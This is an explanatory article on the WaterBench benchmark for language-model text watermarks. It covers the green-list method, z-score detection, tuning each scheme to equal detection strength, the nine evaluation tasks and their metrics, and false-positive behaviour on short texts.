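# WaterBench: a benchmark for comparing watermarks in language model text

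## How text watermarks work and how they were tested before WaterBench

WaterBench is a benchmark for comparing watermarks in text written by language models. Each watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds to the text as the model generates it. Readers should not notice the pattern, but a program that knows the rule behind it can find it. In *WaterBench*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2023), at Tsinghua and Beihang universities in Beijing, asked how much a watermark harms the text when all the watermarks compared are equally easy to detect. The final version of the paper, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), appeared in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2024.

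In January 2023, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known watermarking method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* and said the watermark could be embedded "with negligible impact on text quality". All four schemes in WaterBench's main comparison come from that paper or are based on it.

### The green list

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Before each token the model calculates a raw score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. A function named softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the program draws the next token from them at random. The watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues steps in between the scores and the draw:

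1. The program puts the previous token through a hash function, which turns it into a number. In the private version of the scheme, a secret key goes into the function as well.
2. The number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary in two. A share γ (gamma) of the tokens goes on the green list and the rest on the red list.
3. The program adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token.
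4. Softmax turns the altered scores into probabilities, and the program draws the next token.

At the following position the procedure starts again with a new seed, so a word that is green after "the" may well be red after "a". If lₖ is the logit of token k, the new probability of that token is

pₖ = exp(lₖ + δ) / D for a green token, and pₖ = exp(lₖ) / D for a red one,

where D is the sum of exp(lᵢ + δ) over all green tokens plus the sum of exp(lᵢ) over all red ones. (The WaterBench paper prints a shorter formula that leaves δ out of the denominator. Its probabilities would add up to more than one.) In effect the watermark multiplies the odds of green against red by e^δ. Where the two lists would otherwise be equally likely, δ = 2 raises the chance of a green token from 50 to 88 percent.

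The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. It needs only the text and the rule, including the key if there is one. It goes through the text, rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are green. Someone who wrote the text without knowing the rule should hit the green list with a share γ of the tokens, give or take some luck. The z-score expresses the surplus in standard deviations:

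z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T),

where G is the number of green tokens among T. Take a text of 200 tokens and γ = 0.5. Chance alone gives about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. To pass z = 4, the usual threshold, the text needs 129. An unwatermarked text gets that far about 3 times in 100,000.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested their watermark on 200-token continuations of news articles. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the watermarked texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, well above this threshold, and the detector identified 98.4 percent of them. With δ = 1, it identified only 76.7 percent.

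Detection depends on text length as much as on δ. Even if every token is green, z cannot exceed √(T(1 − γ)/γ). To reach a z-score of 4, a text needs at least 16 tokens at γ = 0.5 and six at γ = 0.25. An answer of two or three words is too short to reach that score at either setting, however large δ is. A smaller green list lowers the minimum length, because each green token is less likely to occur by chance, but it also leaves the model fewer favoured words.

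The 3-in-100,000 figure assumes that each token is an independent trial, which isn't always true of real text. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one chance assignment. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues measured this effect in their second paper on the subject, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), and found that false alarms were somewhat more common than the formula predicts. Counting each repeated pair of tokens only once removed the discrepancy.

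### Why predictable text is hard to watermark

A watermark works by choosing among words that would do equally well, so it needs places where the model has a choice. Entropy measures how much choice there is. It is high when many tokens are plausible and low when one is nearly certain. For example, after "Barack", a model almost always continues with "Obama". If "Obama" is on the red list, a rule that forbids red tokens will force the model to use another word, which spoils the sentence.

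Adding δ is gentler than banning red tokens. Suppose the model gives "Obama" a probability of 99 percent, and the other 1 percent splits evenly between green and red tokens. If "Obama" is red, it still keeps 96 percent with δ = 2. The word gives the detector almost no evidence of a watermark, though, and a human writer would have used it too. Much computer code is similarly predictable, since the opening of a loop largely determines what follows. A moderate δ is needed to preserve such likely red tokens. With δ = 10, "Obama" keeps less than 1 percent, and the watermark behaves almost as if it banned red tokens.

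Kirchenbauer and colleagues made the dependence on entropy exact. They defined a quantity named spike entropy, S, which is the sum over all tokens of pₖ / (1 + m·pₖ), where pₖ is the model's original probability for token k and m is a constant that depends on γ and δ. If S is the average over the positions in a text, the expected number of green tokens is at least

T · S · γe^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ).

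For 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, this lower bound ranges from 100, the number expected by chance, when the model has no choice of token, to about 176 when it spreads its probability evenly over a large vocabulary. The news continuations had an average S of 0.807, which gives a bound of 142, and their actual average was 159.5. The texts that escaped detection were mostly low in entropy, either passages the model had memorised or rigid templates such as the dateline of a sports report.

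Tests of answer quality on factual questions show the same thing. In the second paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, to the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 model. It answered 52.3 percent correctly without a watermark and 51.7 percent with one. The watermark did little harm because hardly any of it got into the answers, which had an average z-score of 0.47.

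### The four schemes

The simplest version is the *hard watermark*, in which the program picks only green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues offered it as a proof of concept that is easy to analyse and difficult to remove. But it can block the obvious next word. For example, "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", which the program can't write if "Obama" is on the red list. They therefore proposed the *soft watermark*, which is the procedure with δ described above.

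Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, simplified the soft watermark by dropping the hash. Their *fixed-list watermark* draws one green list at the start and uses it at every position. (The WaterBench paper calls this scheme "GPT watermark", and much of the later literature calls it "Unigram".) Using a fixed list makes the watermark more resistant to editing. When each list depends on the previous token, replacing one word can affect how the detector counts both that word and the next, whose list it can no longer rebuild. Swapping every other word for a synonym can ruin the detection altogether. With a fixed list, an edit affects only the token it touches, and Zhao and colleagues proved that their scheme withstands twice as many edits. A drawback of this design is that a word on the red list is at a disadvantage throughout the text instead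 of only after certain words.

The *V2 watermark* is WaterBench's name for the revised scheme in the second paper of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. The scheme has several options, including which hash to use. With the original hash, LeftHash, the list depends only on the previous token, so an outsider with enough text could work out the lists by noting which words follow a given token less often than expected. SelfHash makes this harder because whether a candidate token counts as green depends on the candidate itself as well as on tokens before it.

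The other option concerns detection only. Suppose someone pastes 100 watermarked tokens, 88 of them green, into a human-written document, for 1,000 tokens in all. With γ = 0.5 the whole document would contain about 538 green tokens, which gives a z-score of 2.4 and no alarm. The pasted stretch on its own has a z-score of 7.6. The *WinMax* detector looks for exactly such stretches. It calculates

z = (g − γn) / √(γ(1 − γ)n)

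for every unbroken run of n tokens in the text, g of them green, and reports the highest value it finds. Searching so many runs also gives luck many more chances, so the usual reading of z = 4 no longer holds, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold by trying the detector on unwatermarked text. In their experiments WinMax clearly beat the ordinary count when only a tenth of a document carried the watermark. With larger shares the two did about equally well. WinMax leaves the writing of the text untouched, which matters for WaterBench, because the V2 and soft watermarks in its tests share the same LeftHash rule and differ only in the detector.

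Another family of schemes, called unbiased watermarks, tries to avoid the damage altogether. An unbiased watermark leaves the model's probability for every next token unchanged on average over all possible keys. However, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025) proved in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* that no detectable watermark can preserve the model's distribution when someone repeats the same prompt under one fixed key.

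### What earlier evaluations left out

Researchers had tested all these schemes by the end of 2023, but Tu and colleagues thought the tests showed little about the drawbacks for users. They supported this criticism with a table of six earlier papers. None of the six measured detection, false alarms and text quality together in one run, so researchers could make a watermark look better than it was by measuring detection at a strong setting and quality at a weak one. Each paper covered one to three tasks, often the continuation of news articles from C4, a large collection of web text. According to the table, none tested whether a watermarked model still follows instructions.

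Four of the six, again by that count, judged quality by perplexity. This is a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, usually a larger one than the model that wrote it. If the scoring model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_T, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T),

and a low value means that the scoring model would have expected most of the words. The measure is cheap and needs no human judges. But it is a measure of fluency, and a fluent text can be useless. One of the unwatermarked samples that Kirchenbauer and colleagues printed credits the Bee Gees with a 1990 hit called "Don't Stop Believing", which is a song by Journey. Its perplexity is a low 3.15.

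The narrow choice of tasks is a separate weakness that better metrics would not fix. The survey *SoK* (2024) points out that a watermark may do serious harm on prompts that an experiment leaves out. Continuing a news article is easier to watermark well than answering a question with one right answer, because an article can go on in many acceptable ways.

The table somewhat understates earlier testing. In their second paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured perplexity, how varied the watermarked text was, and how far its meaning drifted from that of unwatermarked text, and they asked human judges which text they preferred. The paper also includes the TriviaQA test, but that test involves a model from late 2023, so Tu and colleagues may not have seen it in time. Instruction following had also received some testing. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi,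 Thickstun and colleagues (2023) proposed an unbiased scheme and tried it on 200 user instructions with Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions. Only about a quarter of the answers were detectable at the 1 percent significance level, although half of the answers ran to 100 tokens or more. They also gave examples, such as a request for a list of 20 movies, where watermarks that hash the preceding tokens made the answers noticeably worse. But there was still no systematic score for such answers across several watermarks.

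The strongest of these complaints is that watermarks were compared at unequal settings, and the same paper illustrates it. Kuditipudi and colleagues measured how much text two versions of their watermark and the soft watermark each need for a confident detection. The weaker version needed slightly less text than the soft watermark at δ = 1. The stronger version, which needs only a half to a third as many tokens as the weaker one, needed slightly less than the soft watermark at δ = 2. The weaker version therefore beats the soft watermark at δ = 1 but loses to it at δ = 2. Kuditipudi and colleagues warned that the schemes were not directly comparable, since the soft watermark distorts the text and theirs does not. Raising δ makes the soft watermark easier to detect but lowers the quality of the text, so readers learn little about either scheme from a ranking that counts only detection or only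 quality. WaterBench therefore tunes every watermark to the same detection rate before it scores the text.

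## Setting every watermark to the same detection strength

Comparing watermarks at different detection rates can be misleading. When Tu and colleagues tuned four watermarks on Llama 2 to a detection rate of about 70 percent, the fixed-list watermark had the lowest quality score, 14.5 out of 100. At about 95 percent, the highest score among the four was 11.2. Comparing the fixed-list watermark at 70 percent with the others at 95 percent would therefore rank the worst watermark first.

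Using the same γ and δ for every watermark would not make the comparison fair. The hard watermark has no δ, and the V2 watermark has its own detector, WinMax. Detection rates can also differ widely at the same δ. In *DMark* (2025), a study of green-list watermarks for diffusion language models, which need not write from left to right, the detector caught 96.6 percent of texts at δ = 2 and γ = 0.25, but 60.6 percent at the same δ with γ = 0.75. The detector's threshold also affects the detection rate. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised it from z = 4 to z = 5 for texts written with δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, detection fell from 76.7 to 50.4 percent.

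### The search for equal strength

Tu and colleagues equalise the detection rate across watermarks and let their settings differ. They define *watermarking strength* as the true positive rate, which is the share of watermarked texts that the detector flags. The term comes from image watermarking, where a stronger watermark is one that a detector finds more reliably. Strength in WaterBench does not measure whether a watermark survives editing, which other benchmarks such as *MarkMyWords* test.

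For each model and each scheme, the procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers set the threshold to z = 4 and start from default values of γ and δ.
2. They run a grid search, trying combinations of γ and δ until the detector flags close to 95 percent of the watermarked texts, or 70 percent for the weaker level. A larger δ raises the rate and a larger γ lowers it. They aim to change the settings as little as possible.
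3. They move the threshold slightly to bring the rate closer to the target.
4. They freeze all the settings and measure detection and quality in the same run.

Tu and colleagues point out that moving the threshold alone, though simpler, may not reach the target rate if γ and δ stay fixed. To add a new watermark to the benchmark, a researcher has to find settings that give a strength of, for instance, 0.95 and then run the published code. The procedure does not cover schemes that adapt their strength to each text.

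For the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the search ended with these settings:

| Watermark | γ at 0.95 | δ at 0.95 | Threshold at 0.95 | γ at 0.7 | δ at 0.7 | Threshold at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.25 | none | 4.3 | 0.75 | none | 4.2 |
| Soft | 0.1 | 10 | 4.0 | 0.75 | 15 | 4.2 |
| Fixed-list | 0.1 | 10 | 4.2 | 0.65 | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| V2 | 0.25 | 15 | 4.1 | 0.75 | 15 | 3.8 |

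The captions of the result tables all give the threshold as 4, but the actual values for Llama 2 range from 3.8 to 4.3. For InternLM, the other main model, the soft watermark's threshold is only 3.2. In theory, a threshold of 3.2 falsely flags about 7 in 10,000 unwatermarked texts, compared with fewer than 1 in 100,000 at 4.3, so watermarks set to the same strength can have different false positive rates.

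To lower the detection strength from 0.95 to 0.7, the search enlarged every green list and either kept δ the same or raised it, so the push towards green tokens was no weaker at the lower level.

### One average over short and long texts

The watermarks are closely matched in strength across the benchmark as a whole. On Llama 2, their detection rates run from 94.1 to 96.7 percent at the stronger level and from 69.4 to 70.7 percent at the weaker one. But these rates are averages over 2,405 very different texts, produced from 200 prompts for each of WaterBench's eight tasks and 805 instructions from a collection named AlpacaFarm.

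The published rates for each task show how Tu and colleagues formed the average. For the hard watermark at 0.95, they add up to about 2,292 flagged texts out of 2,405. That is 95.3 percent, exactly the overall figure in the paper. A plain average of the nine task rates would be 93.7 percent. Every text therefore counts equally, and AlpacaFarm supplies a third of the total. (In the overall quality score each task counts equally, so AlpacaFarm has a weight of only one ninth.)

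Because the search controls only this pooled rate, the strength on a particular kind of task can be far from the target. The following table gives the lowest and highest detection rate among the four watermarks on Llama 2, in percent:

| Kind of task | Texts | Strength 0.95 | Strength 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question, short answer | 400 | 83.8–95.8 | 0–11.8 |
| Short question, long answer | 400 | 99.8–100 | 99.5–100 |
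| Long input, short answer | 400 | 80.2–85.0 | 25.1–41.2 |
| Long input, long answer | 400 | 100 | 88.8–96.0 |
| AlpacaFarm instructions | 805 | 99.4–100 | 93.4–96.5 |
| All texts | 2,405 | 94.1–96.7 | 69.4–70.7 |

At a nominal strength of 0.7, the detector identified 11.8 percent of the short factual answers with the fixed-list watermark and none of those with the other three watermarks. On long answers, it detected the same watermarks 89 to 100 percent of the time.

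Detection rates also vary widely within the stronger level. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents, the detector found only 62.0 percent of the soft watermark's answers. On Copen, which tests knowledge of concepts, it found 95.5 percent of the fixed-list watermark's answers but 67.5 percent of V2's. Comparing the quality of those two schemes on Copen therefore means comparing watermarks of unequal strength, which the procedure was meant to prevent.

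Tu and colleagues also tried two versions of an unbiased watermark, but did not set either to a target detection strength. On average, the detector found 54.4 percent of the texts from one and 64.6 percent from the other. The rates again varied widely by task, from 0 and 3 percent on short factual answers to at least 99 percent on long answers to short questions.

### Why the detector misses short answers

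The cause is mostly arithmetic. Even an all-green text of T tokens has a z-score of only √(T(1 − γ)/γ). Requiring this to be at least 4 and squaring both sides gives the minimum length:

T ≥ 16γ / (1 − γ).

The minimum is 2 tokens at γ = 0.1 and 6 at γ = 0.25, but 48 at γ = 0.75.

With the exact thresholds in the settings table, the minimum length at strength 0.7 is 53 tokens for the hard and soft watermarks, 44 for V2, and 30 for the fixed-list watermark, whose γ is 0.65. Only the fixed-list watermark scored above zero on short factual answers, probably because some of its answers reached 30 tokens while none from the other schemes reached their higher minimums. The reference answers for these tasks average no more than three words, but Llama 2 tends to write more, often with an introductory phrase such as "Sure thing!".

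Text length still affects detection above the minimum. Suppose a watermark has γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, and the model has so much choice that each token has an 88 percent chance of being green. A 10-token text is too short to pass z = 4. By the binomial formula, the detector would flag about 29 percent of 20-token texts and 97 percent of 50-token texts. The watermark is the same in each case, so a detection rate depends on the mix of text lengths as much as on the scheme.

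### How short answers drive up δ

The mix of texts in WaterBench also affects how strong the watermark must be to reach a given detection rate. The two kinds of task with short answers contribute 800 texts, and the rest contribute 1,605, or 66.7 percent of the total. If the detector catches all the longer texts, it needs to catch only 79 of the short answers to reach 70 percent overall, but 680 of them (85 percent) to reach 95 percent.

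Detecting that many short answers requires a small green list, because with a large one, a short answer can't reach the detection threshold even if every token is green. It also requires a strong bias, because a short answer can contain only a few red tokens and still be detected. At γ = 0.25, for example, a ten-token answer needs at least eight green tokens to pass z = 4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had noted that a small γ and a large δ make a watermark strong on short texts, and warned that a stronger watermark may distort the text.

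Every WaterBench setting with a δ, for both main models and at both strengths, has a δ of at least 10. A δ of 10 multiplies the odds of a green token by over 22,000, and a δ of 15 by about 3.3 million, compared with 7.4 at δ = 2. Even at δ = 10, a red token is as likely as a green one only where the unwatermarked model gives all the green tokens together a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so the soft watermark is nearly a hard one.

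The results are consistent with this calculation. At strength 0.7, the hard and soft watermarks have the same γ and threshold, and differ only in whether red tokens are forbidden or very unlikely. Both have an overall detection rate of 70.7 percent, and their quality scores are 18.4 and 18.6.

A formula from Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning*, puts a number on the difference between weak and strong settings. They measure distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the model's original probability for the whole green list is γ, the distortion per token is

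D = δγ′ − ln(1 + γ(e^δ − 1)), with γ′ = γe^δ / (1 + γ(e^δ − 1)),

where γ′ is the probability of a green token after watermarking. As δ grows, D approaches a ceiling of −ln γ, which is the distortion of a hard watermark. For WaterBench's soft watermark at strength 0.95, with γ = 0.1 and δ = 10, D is 2.298 and the ceiling is 2.303. For γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, D is only 0.33. The formula treats the green list as a fair sample of the model's preferences, so it fits open-ended writing better than passages with one obvious next word.

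Long texts need much less bias than this. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4 percent of 200-token news continuations with δ = 2. With γ = 0.1, a 200-token text with only green tokens would have a z-score of 42, more than ten times the threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used an older model without chat training, and a chat model's answers may be more predictable and so harder to watermark. But in *MarkMyWords*, which includes the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model as WaterBench, their scheme needed fewer than 100 tokens for detection, with no perceivable loss of quality on natural-language tasks.

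Pooling can still make sense for a company that runs a chatbot, since it doesn't know how long each answer will be and may want one setting for everything. The results at the 0.95 level show how much such a setting damages the text if the company insists on detecting answers of a few words. Most companies would have little reason to insist on this, since a human could easily have written the same words. For a company that cares mainly about essays or articles, the settings are much stronger than necessary, so the results probably exaggerate the damage to long texts.

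### One setting or a whole curve

Many combinations of γ and δ give the same detection strength. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated only one for each scheme, and they encourage others to explore the rest. Their appendix shows that the choice matters. On Llama 2, the soft watermark in the main results had a detection rate of 94.9 percent and a quality score of 10.7. A second version, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 15, did better on both, with 96.7 percent and 11.0, but Tu and colleagues chose the first because its detection rate was closer to 95 percent.

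Tu and colleagues also concede that a fuller comparison would plot each scheme's Pareto frontier, the curve of results that no other setting beats on both detection and quality. To draw it, researchers hold the false positive rate fixed, run the scheme at many strengths, and plot the detection rate against quality. Tu and colleagues decided against this because of the computing time it would take and because they wanted new watermarks to be easy to add.

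Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do plot the curve. In *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026), Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues fixed the false positive rate at 1 percent and had Llama 3.1 write 200-token answers to 1,000 questions at each setting. Every answer had the same length, so short texts could not dominate the choice of settings. A new scheme they designed to limit the rise in perplexity gave the best trade-off. It still beat two established unbiased schemes when they measured quality by accuracy on coding and mathematics problems instead.

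Gloaguen and colleagues also compared schemes at the same 95 percent detection rate, which is the target WaterBench uses. They measured how much the answers varied when they asked the model the same question 100 times. The schemes that best preserved quality tended to give the least varied answers. Even at equal detection strength, the ranking of schemes can therefore depend on whether the comparison measures loss of quality or loss of variety.

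The curve can depend on how the model picks its words. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite passages from Dickens while adding a watermark, and ran the green-list scheme at δ = 1, 2 and 4. Gumbel-max, which uses the secret key to replace the random draw of the next token, had the best curve under ordinary random sampling. The other schemes improved considerably with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and continues the most promising ones. For code, they fixed the false positive rate at 1 in 1,000 and found no scheme that combined high detection with a high share of working programs.

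Other researchers have made similar choices. *MarkTune* (2025) contains trade-off curves for 200-token texts, and *VOW* (2026) separately plots how detection improves as texts get longer. In *AUTOMARK*, Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) measured detection at a 1 percent false positive rate on answers of 200 to 300 tokens. They repeated each test with five secret keys and kept the worst result.

Wang and colleagues use theory to avoid most of the trial and error. Besides their formula for distortion, they derived one that predicts the detection rate from γ, δ and text length. Before the model writes anything, a program can search for the γ and δ that give the least distortion at a required detection rate. The researchers tested the method on 50-token texts at a false positive rate of 5 percent, and found that larger green lists caused less distortion when the required detection rate was 80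 percent or more. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had found that a small green list (γ = 0.1) was on the Pareto frontier for 200-token texts. Wang's group measured quality by divergence and Kirchenbauer's by perplexity, and neither identified a γ that is best for every purpose.

WaterBench's single-target rule remains in use. In *WaterSearch*, Lin, Shao and colleagues (2025) aimed for a detection rate of 95 percent when they compared watermarks on Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and InternLM. The actual rates ranged from 93.3 to 99.8 percent.

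## The nine tasks and how errors and quality are scored

After fixing a watermark's settings, Tu and colleagues score the watermarked output on nine tasks taken from existing datasets. They group eight of the tasks by the length of the input and of the answer, since a short answer has little text to carry a watermark. The ninth, a set of user instructions from AlpacaFarm, is open-ended and closer to everyday use of a chatbot. The last column of the table gives the score, out of 100, of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model without a watermark.

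| Category | Dataset and task | Items | Average length, input / reference answer | Metric | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short input, short answer | KoLA: facts about people and things | 200 | 8 / 3.0 | F1 | 5.7 |
| | Copen: knowledge of concepts | 200 | 52 / 1.6 | F1 | 30.0 |
| Short input, long answer | ELI5: questions from a Reddit forum | 200 | 41 / 237 | ROUGE-L | 21.3 |
| | FiQA: questions about finance | 200 | 14 / 251 | ROUGE-L | 21.3 |
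| Long input, short answer | HotpotQA: questions about several documents | 200 | 10,619 / 2.7 | F1 | 25.0 |
| | LCC: the next line of a program | 200 | 2,263 / 9.5 | Edit similarity | 50.0 |
| Long input, long answer | MultiNews: summaries of news articles | 200 | 2,199 / 261 | ROUGE-L | 25.9 |
| | QMSum: summaries of meetings | 200 | 12,458 / 77 | ROUGE-L | 20.7 |
| Open-ended | AlpacaFarm: user instructions | 805 | 33 / 64 | GPT-4 judge | 54.7 |

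The average inputs for HotpotQA and QMSum are longer than either main model can process. Llama 2 accepts about 4,000 tokens at once and this version of InternLM about 8,000. The program therefore shortens many inputs, which probably lowers the scores even without a watermark.

The overall quality score is a plain average of the nine task scores, unlike the detection rate, which is pooled. Llama 2 scores 28.3 without a watermark. Tasks with low starting scores can't lose many points, so a watermark that reduced KoLA to zero would lower the overall score by only 0.6 points, while reducing AlpacaFarm to zero would lower it by 6.1.

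### Scoring against a reference answer

F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. It combines precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the reference is "Japan" and the model writes "He is from Japan", recall is 1 but precision is 1/4, so F1 is 0.4. "Japan" alone would score 1, and "Japanese" would score 0.

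The prompts tell the model to give only the answer, so some penalty for extra words is fair. But a low F1 score doesn't show whether a watermark made the model wrong or just wordy. One Copen question asks whether "Mountains are sites" is true. Llama 2 answered "True" without a watermark and "Sure thing! here is answer according to information at True" with the soft watermark. The reference is "false", so both answers score 0. If it had been "true", the first answer would have scored 1 and the second 0.18. Extra words also give the detector more tokens to count, so wordiness can raise the detection rate while lowering the quality score.

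ROUGE-L scores two texts by the longest series of words they share in the same order, with gaps allowed. A good answer can score low if it uses different words from the reference, which is common when a question has many acceptable answers. A useless answer can score above zero because most English texts share words such as "the" and "of". The scores are therefore more useful for comparing versions of one model than for judging whether an answer is good.

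Edit similarity, the metric for code, is higher when fewer single-character changes are needed to turn one text into the other. In one example, the reference is "device = Device(token=deviceToken)" and the first line from Llama 2 is "dev = Device(deviceToken)". Turning the reference into the model's line takes nine deletions, so the line loses points even though it does the same job.

Tu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring each task with a single metric is a limitation. They suggest adding BERTScore, which compares meaning as well as wording, and FactCC, which checks whether a summary agrees with its source.

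### GPT-4 as a judge

For AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 picks the better of two answers to an instruction, one from the model under test and one from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The tested model's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins. Tu and colleagues shuffle the order of the answers because language models used as judges can favour one position.

A win rate measures how often an answer loses, but not how much worse it is. If a watermark added one odd misspelling to every answer and GPT-4 always preferred the clean alternative, the win rate would fall to zero even if the answers were still useful.

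To check GPT-4's judgments, Tu and colleagues took 100 answers from each of five versions of Llama 2, one without a watermark and four with watermarks at strength 0.7. Three annotators compared each answer with the one from text-davinci-003, casting 1,500 votes in total. The unwatermarked model won 50.3 percent of the human votes and 54.7 percent of GPT-4's. With 100 answers per version, the standard error is about five percentage points, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

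They also measured agreement on individual answers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two judges each pick each of two options half the time, they would agree by chance on 50 percent of cases, and a kappa of 0.6 means they agree on 80 percent. GPT-4's kappa was above 0.6 with every annotator and reached 0.83 with one. The annotators' agreement with each other was around 0.6, so GPT-4 agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves.

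Tu and colleagues did not repeat this check at strength 0.95, the level they used for their main results. Many of the sample answers at that level are full of misspellings or repetition, so people would probably reject most of them too.

A more direct test compares watermarked and unwatermarked answers from the same model. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) did this for an unbiased watermark developed at Meta, using 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages and three annotators per pair. Unlike the WaterBench annotators, these annotators could declare a tie, and 79 percent of the pairs were tied. The watermarked answer won 643 times and the unwatermarked answer 620 times.

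### False positives and short texts

Tu and colleagues measure false positives by running the detector on the datasets' reference answers, which they describe as mainly in the style of human experts. The true negative rate is the share of these answers that the detector does not flag. Tu and colleagues did not test the model's own unwatermarked answers, though they acknowledge that any text without a watermark could be used as a negative example. Human writing is a sensible choice if the main worry is a false accusation, but many of the references are far shorter than the model's answers to the same questions.

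At most settings, the true negative rate is almost certain to be high when the references are short. For the hard watermark at strength 0.95, with γ = 0.25 and a threshold of 4.3, the detector can't flag a text of fewer than seven tokens. A true negative rate of 100 percent on KoLA and Copen is therefore weak evidence that the detector is reliable, because their references are so short.

At γ = 0.1, short texts cause the opposite problem. Two tokens are both green by chance 1 time in 100, and their z-score is

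z = (2 − 0.2) / √(0.1 × 0.9 × 2) = 4.24.

This passes the soft watermark's threshold of 4.0, which in theory only about 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts should pass. The false positive rate for two-token texts is therefore about 300 times the theoretical rate. The theory assumes that the count of green tokens follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. As *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) points out, the z-test is meant for large samples, where this is a good approximation. With γ = 0.1, the approximation improves slowly as texts get longer. The exact binomial formula gives a false positive rate of 16 in 10,000 for 10 tokens and still about 2 in 10,000 for 200 tokens.

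The measured rates fit this arithmetic. The soft watermark at γ = 0.1 had true negative rates of 99.3 percent on KoLA and 98.0 percent on Copen, or false positive rates of 0.7 and 2.0 percent. The fixed-list watermark had the same γ and a threshold of 4.2, which a text of two green tokens also passes, but the detector flagged none of the references on either task. Chance may explain part of the difference, since some Copen answers are only "true" or "false", and identical texts always get the same z-score under a given key.

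The fixed-list watermark did worse on long answers. Its true negative rate was 91.5 percent on ELI5 and 93.5 percent on FiQA, so the detector wrongly flagged 17 and 13 of the 200 references in each. This is likely because its single green list contains several common words. In a text of 250 tokens, 25 green tokens are expected by chance and the detector flags the text at 45, so a few frequent words can add many of the extra 20. The detector flagged none of the equally long MultiNews references, so the words may be common in informal answers but rare in news, such as "you".

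The larger Llama 2 model, with 13 billion parameters, had the same average true negative rate on these two tasks, 92.5 percent, and the same rate on AlpacaFarm, 95.8 percent. The rates would be expected to match if the key and settings were the same, because the detector scores only the references and doesn't use the language model. The rates therefore describe one green list, and another key could give much better or worse results.

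Two hundred references are also too few to confirm a very low false positive rate. *TANGO* (2026), a study of watermarks for diffusion language models, reports no false positives among 500 unwatermarked texts at z > 4, and calculates that the true rate could still be as high as 0.74 percent. By the same method, if a test found no false positives among 200 references, the true rate could still be as high as 1.8 percent.

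Recent studies use much larger samples. *VOW* includes a test on a million unwatermarked texts, with thresholds that should produce ten false positives. The ordinary detector produced exactly ten with LeftHash, the rule behind WaterBench's soft and V2 watermarks, but 136 with SelfHash. *VOW*'s own detector, which counts each repeated combination of tokens once and calculates the exact binomial probability instead of a z-score, produced six. With an exact test, at γ = 0.1 and a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, even an all-green text would need five tokens to be flagged, compared with two when using a z-score. Sander and colleagues also removed repetitions and tested a million Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. Their measured false positive rate closely followed the theoretical one down to about 1 in 10,000.

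Another remedy is to set the threshold from the scores of real unwatermarked text. In *ChainMark* (2026), this lowered the false positive rate from 2.1 to 1.2 percent, against a target of 1 percent, and the detector still identified every watermarked text. Tu and colleagues adjusted their thresholds only to match the true positive rate.

### Running the code and reusing the tasks

Tu and colleagues released the data and four programs, which a researcher runs in this order:

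1. *pred.py* generates the answers. The user chooses the model, the watermark, γ and δ, and can run one dataset or all nine.
2. *detect.py* calculates a z-score for each answer.
3. *eval.py* scores the quality of the answers, using GPT-4 for AlpacaFarm.
4. *detect_human.py* runs the detector on the reference answers to find false positives.

The code also sets a maximum answer length for each dataset. Users may change this limit, which can affect the results considerably. *From Trade-off to Synergy* (2025), which uses some of the tasks, limits answers to 16 tokens for Copen and 512 for MultiNews. At γ = 0.5, 16 tokens is the minimum for detection at z = 4.

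Later researchers have often used the tasks without the rest of the procedure. Lin and colleagues ran all nine at a common target strength and added a second code dataset. Wu and colleagues used only two tasks, as did *Improved Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025). *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) used four of the datasets (KoLA, Copen, MultiNews and a set of long-form questions) to test two watermarks designed for predictable text. It kept WaterBench's F1 and ROUGE-L scores and built on its code, but did not set the watermarks to equal strength.

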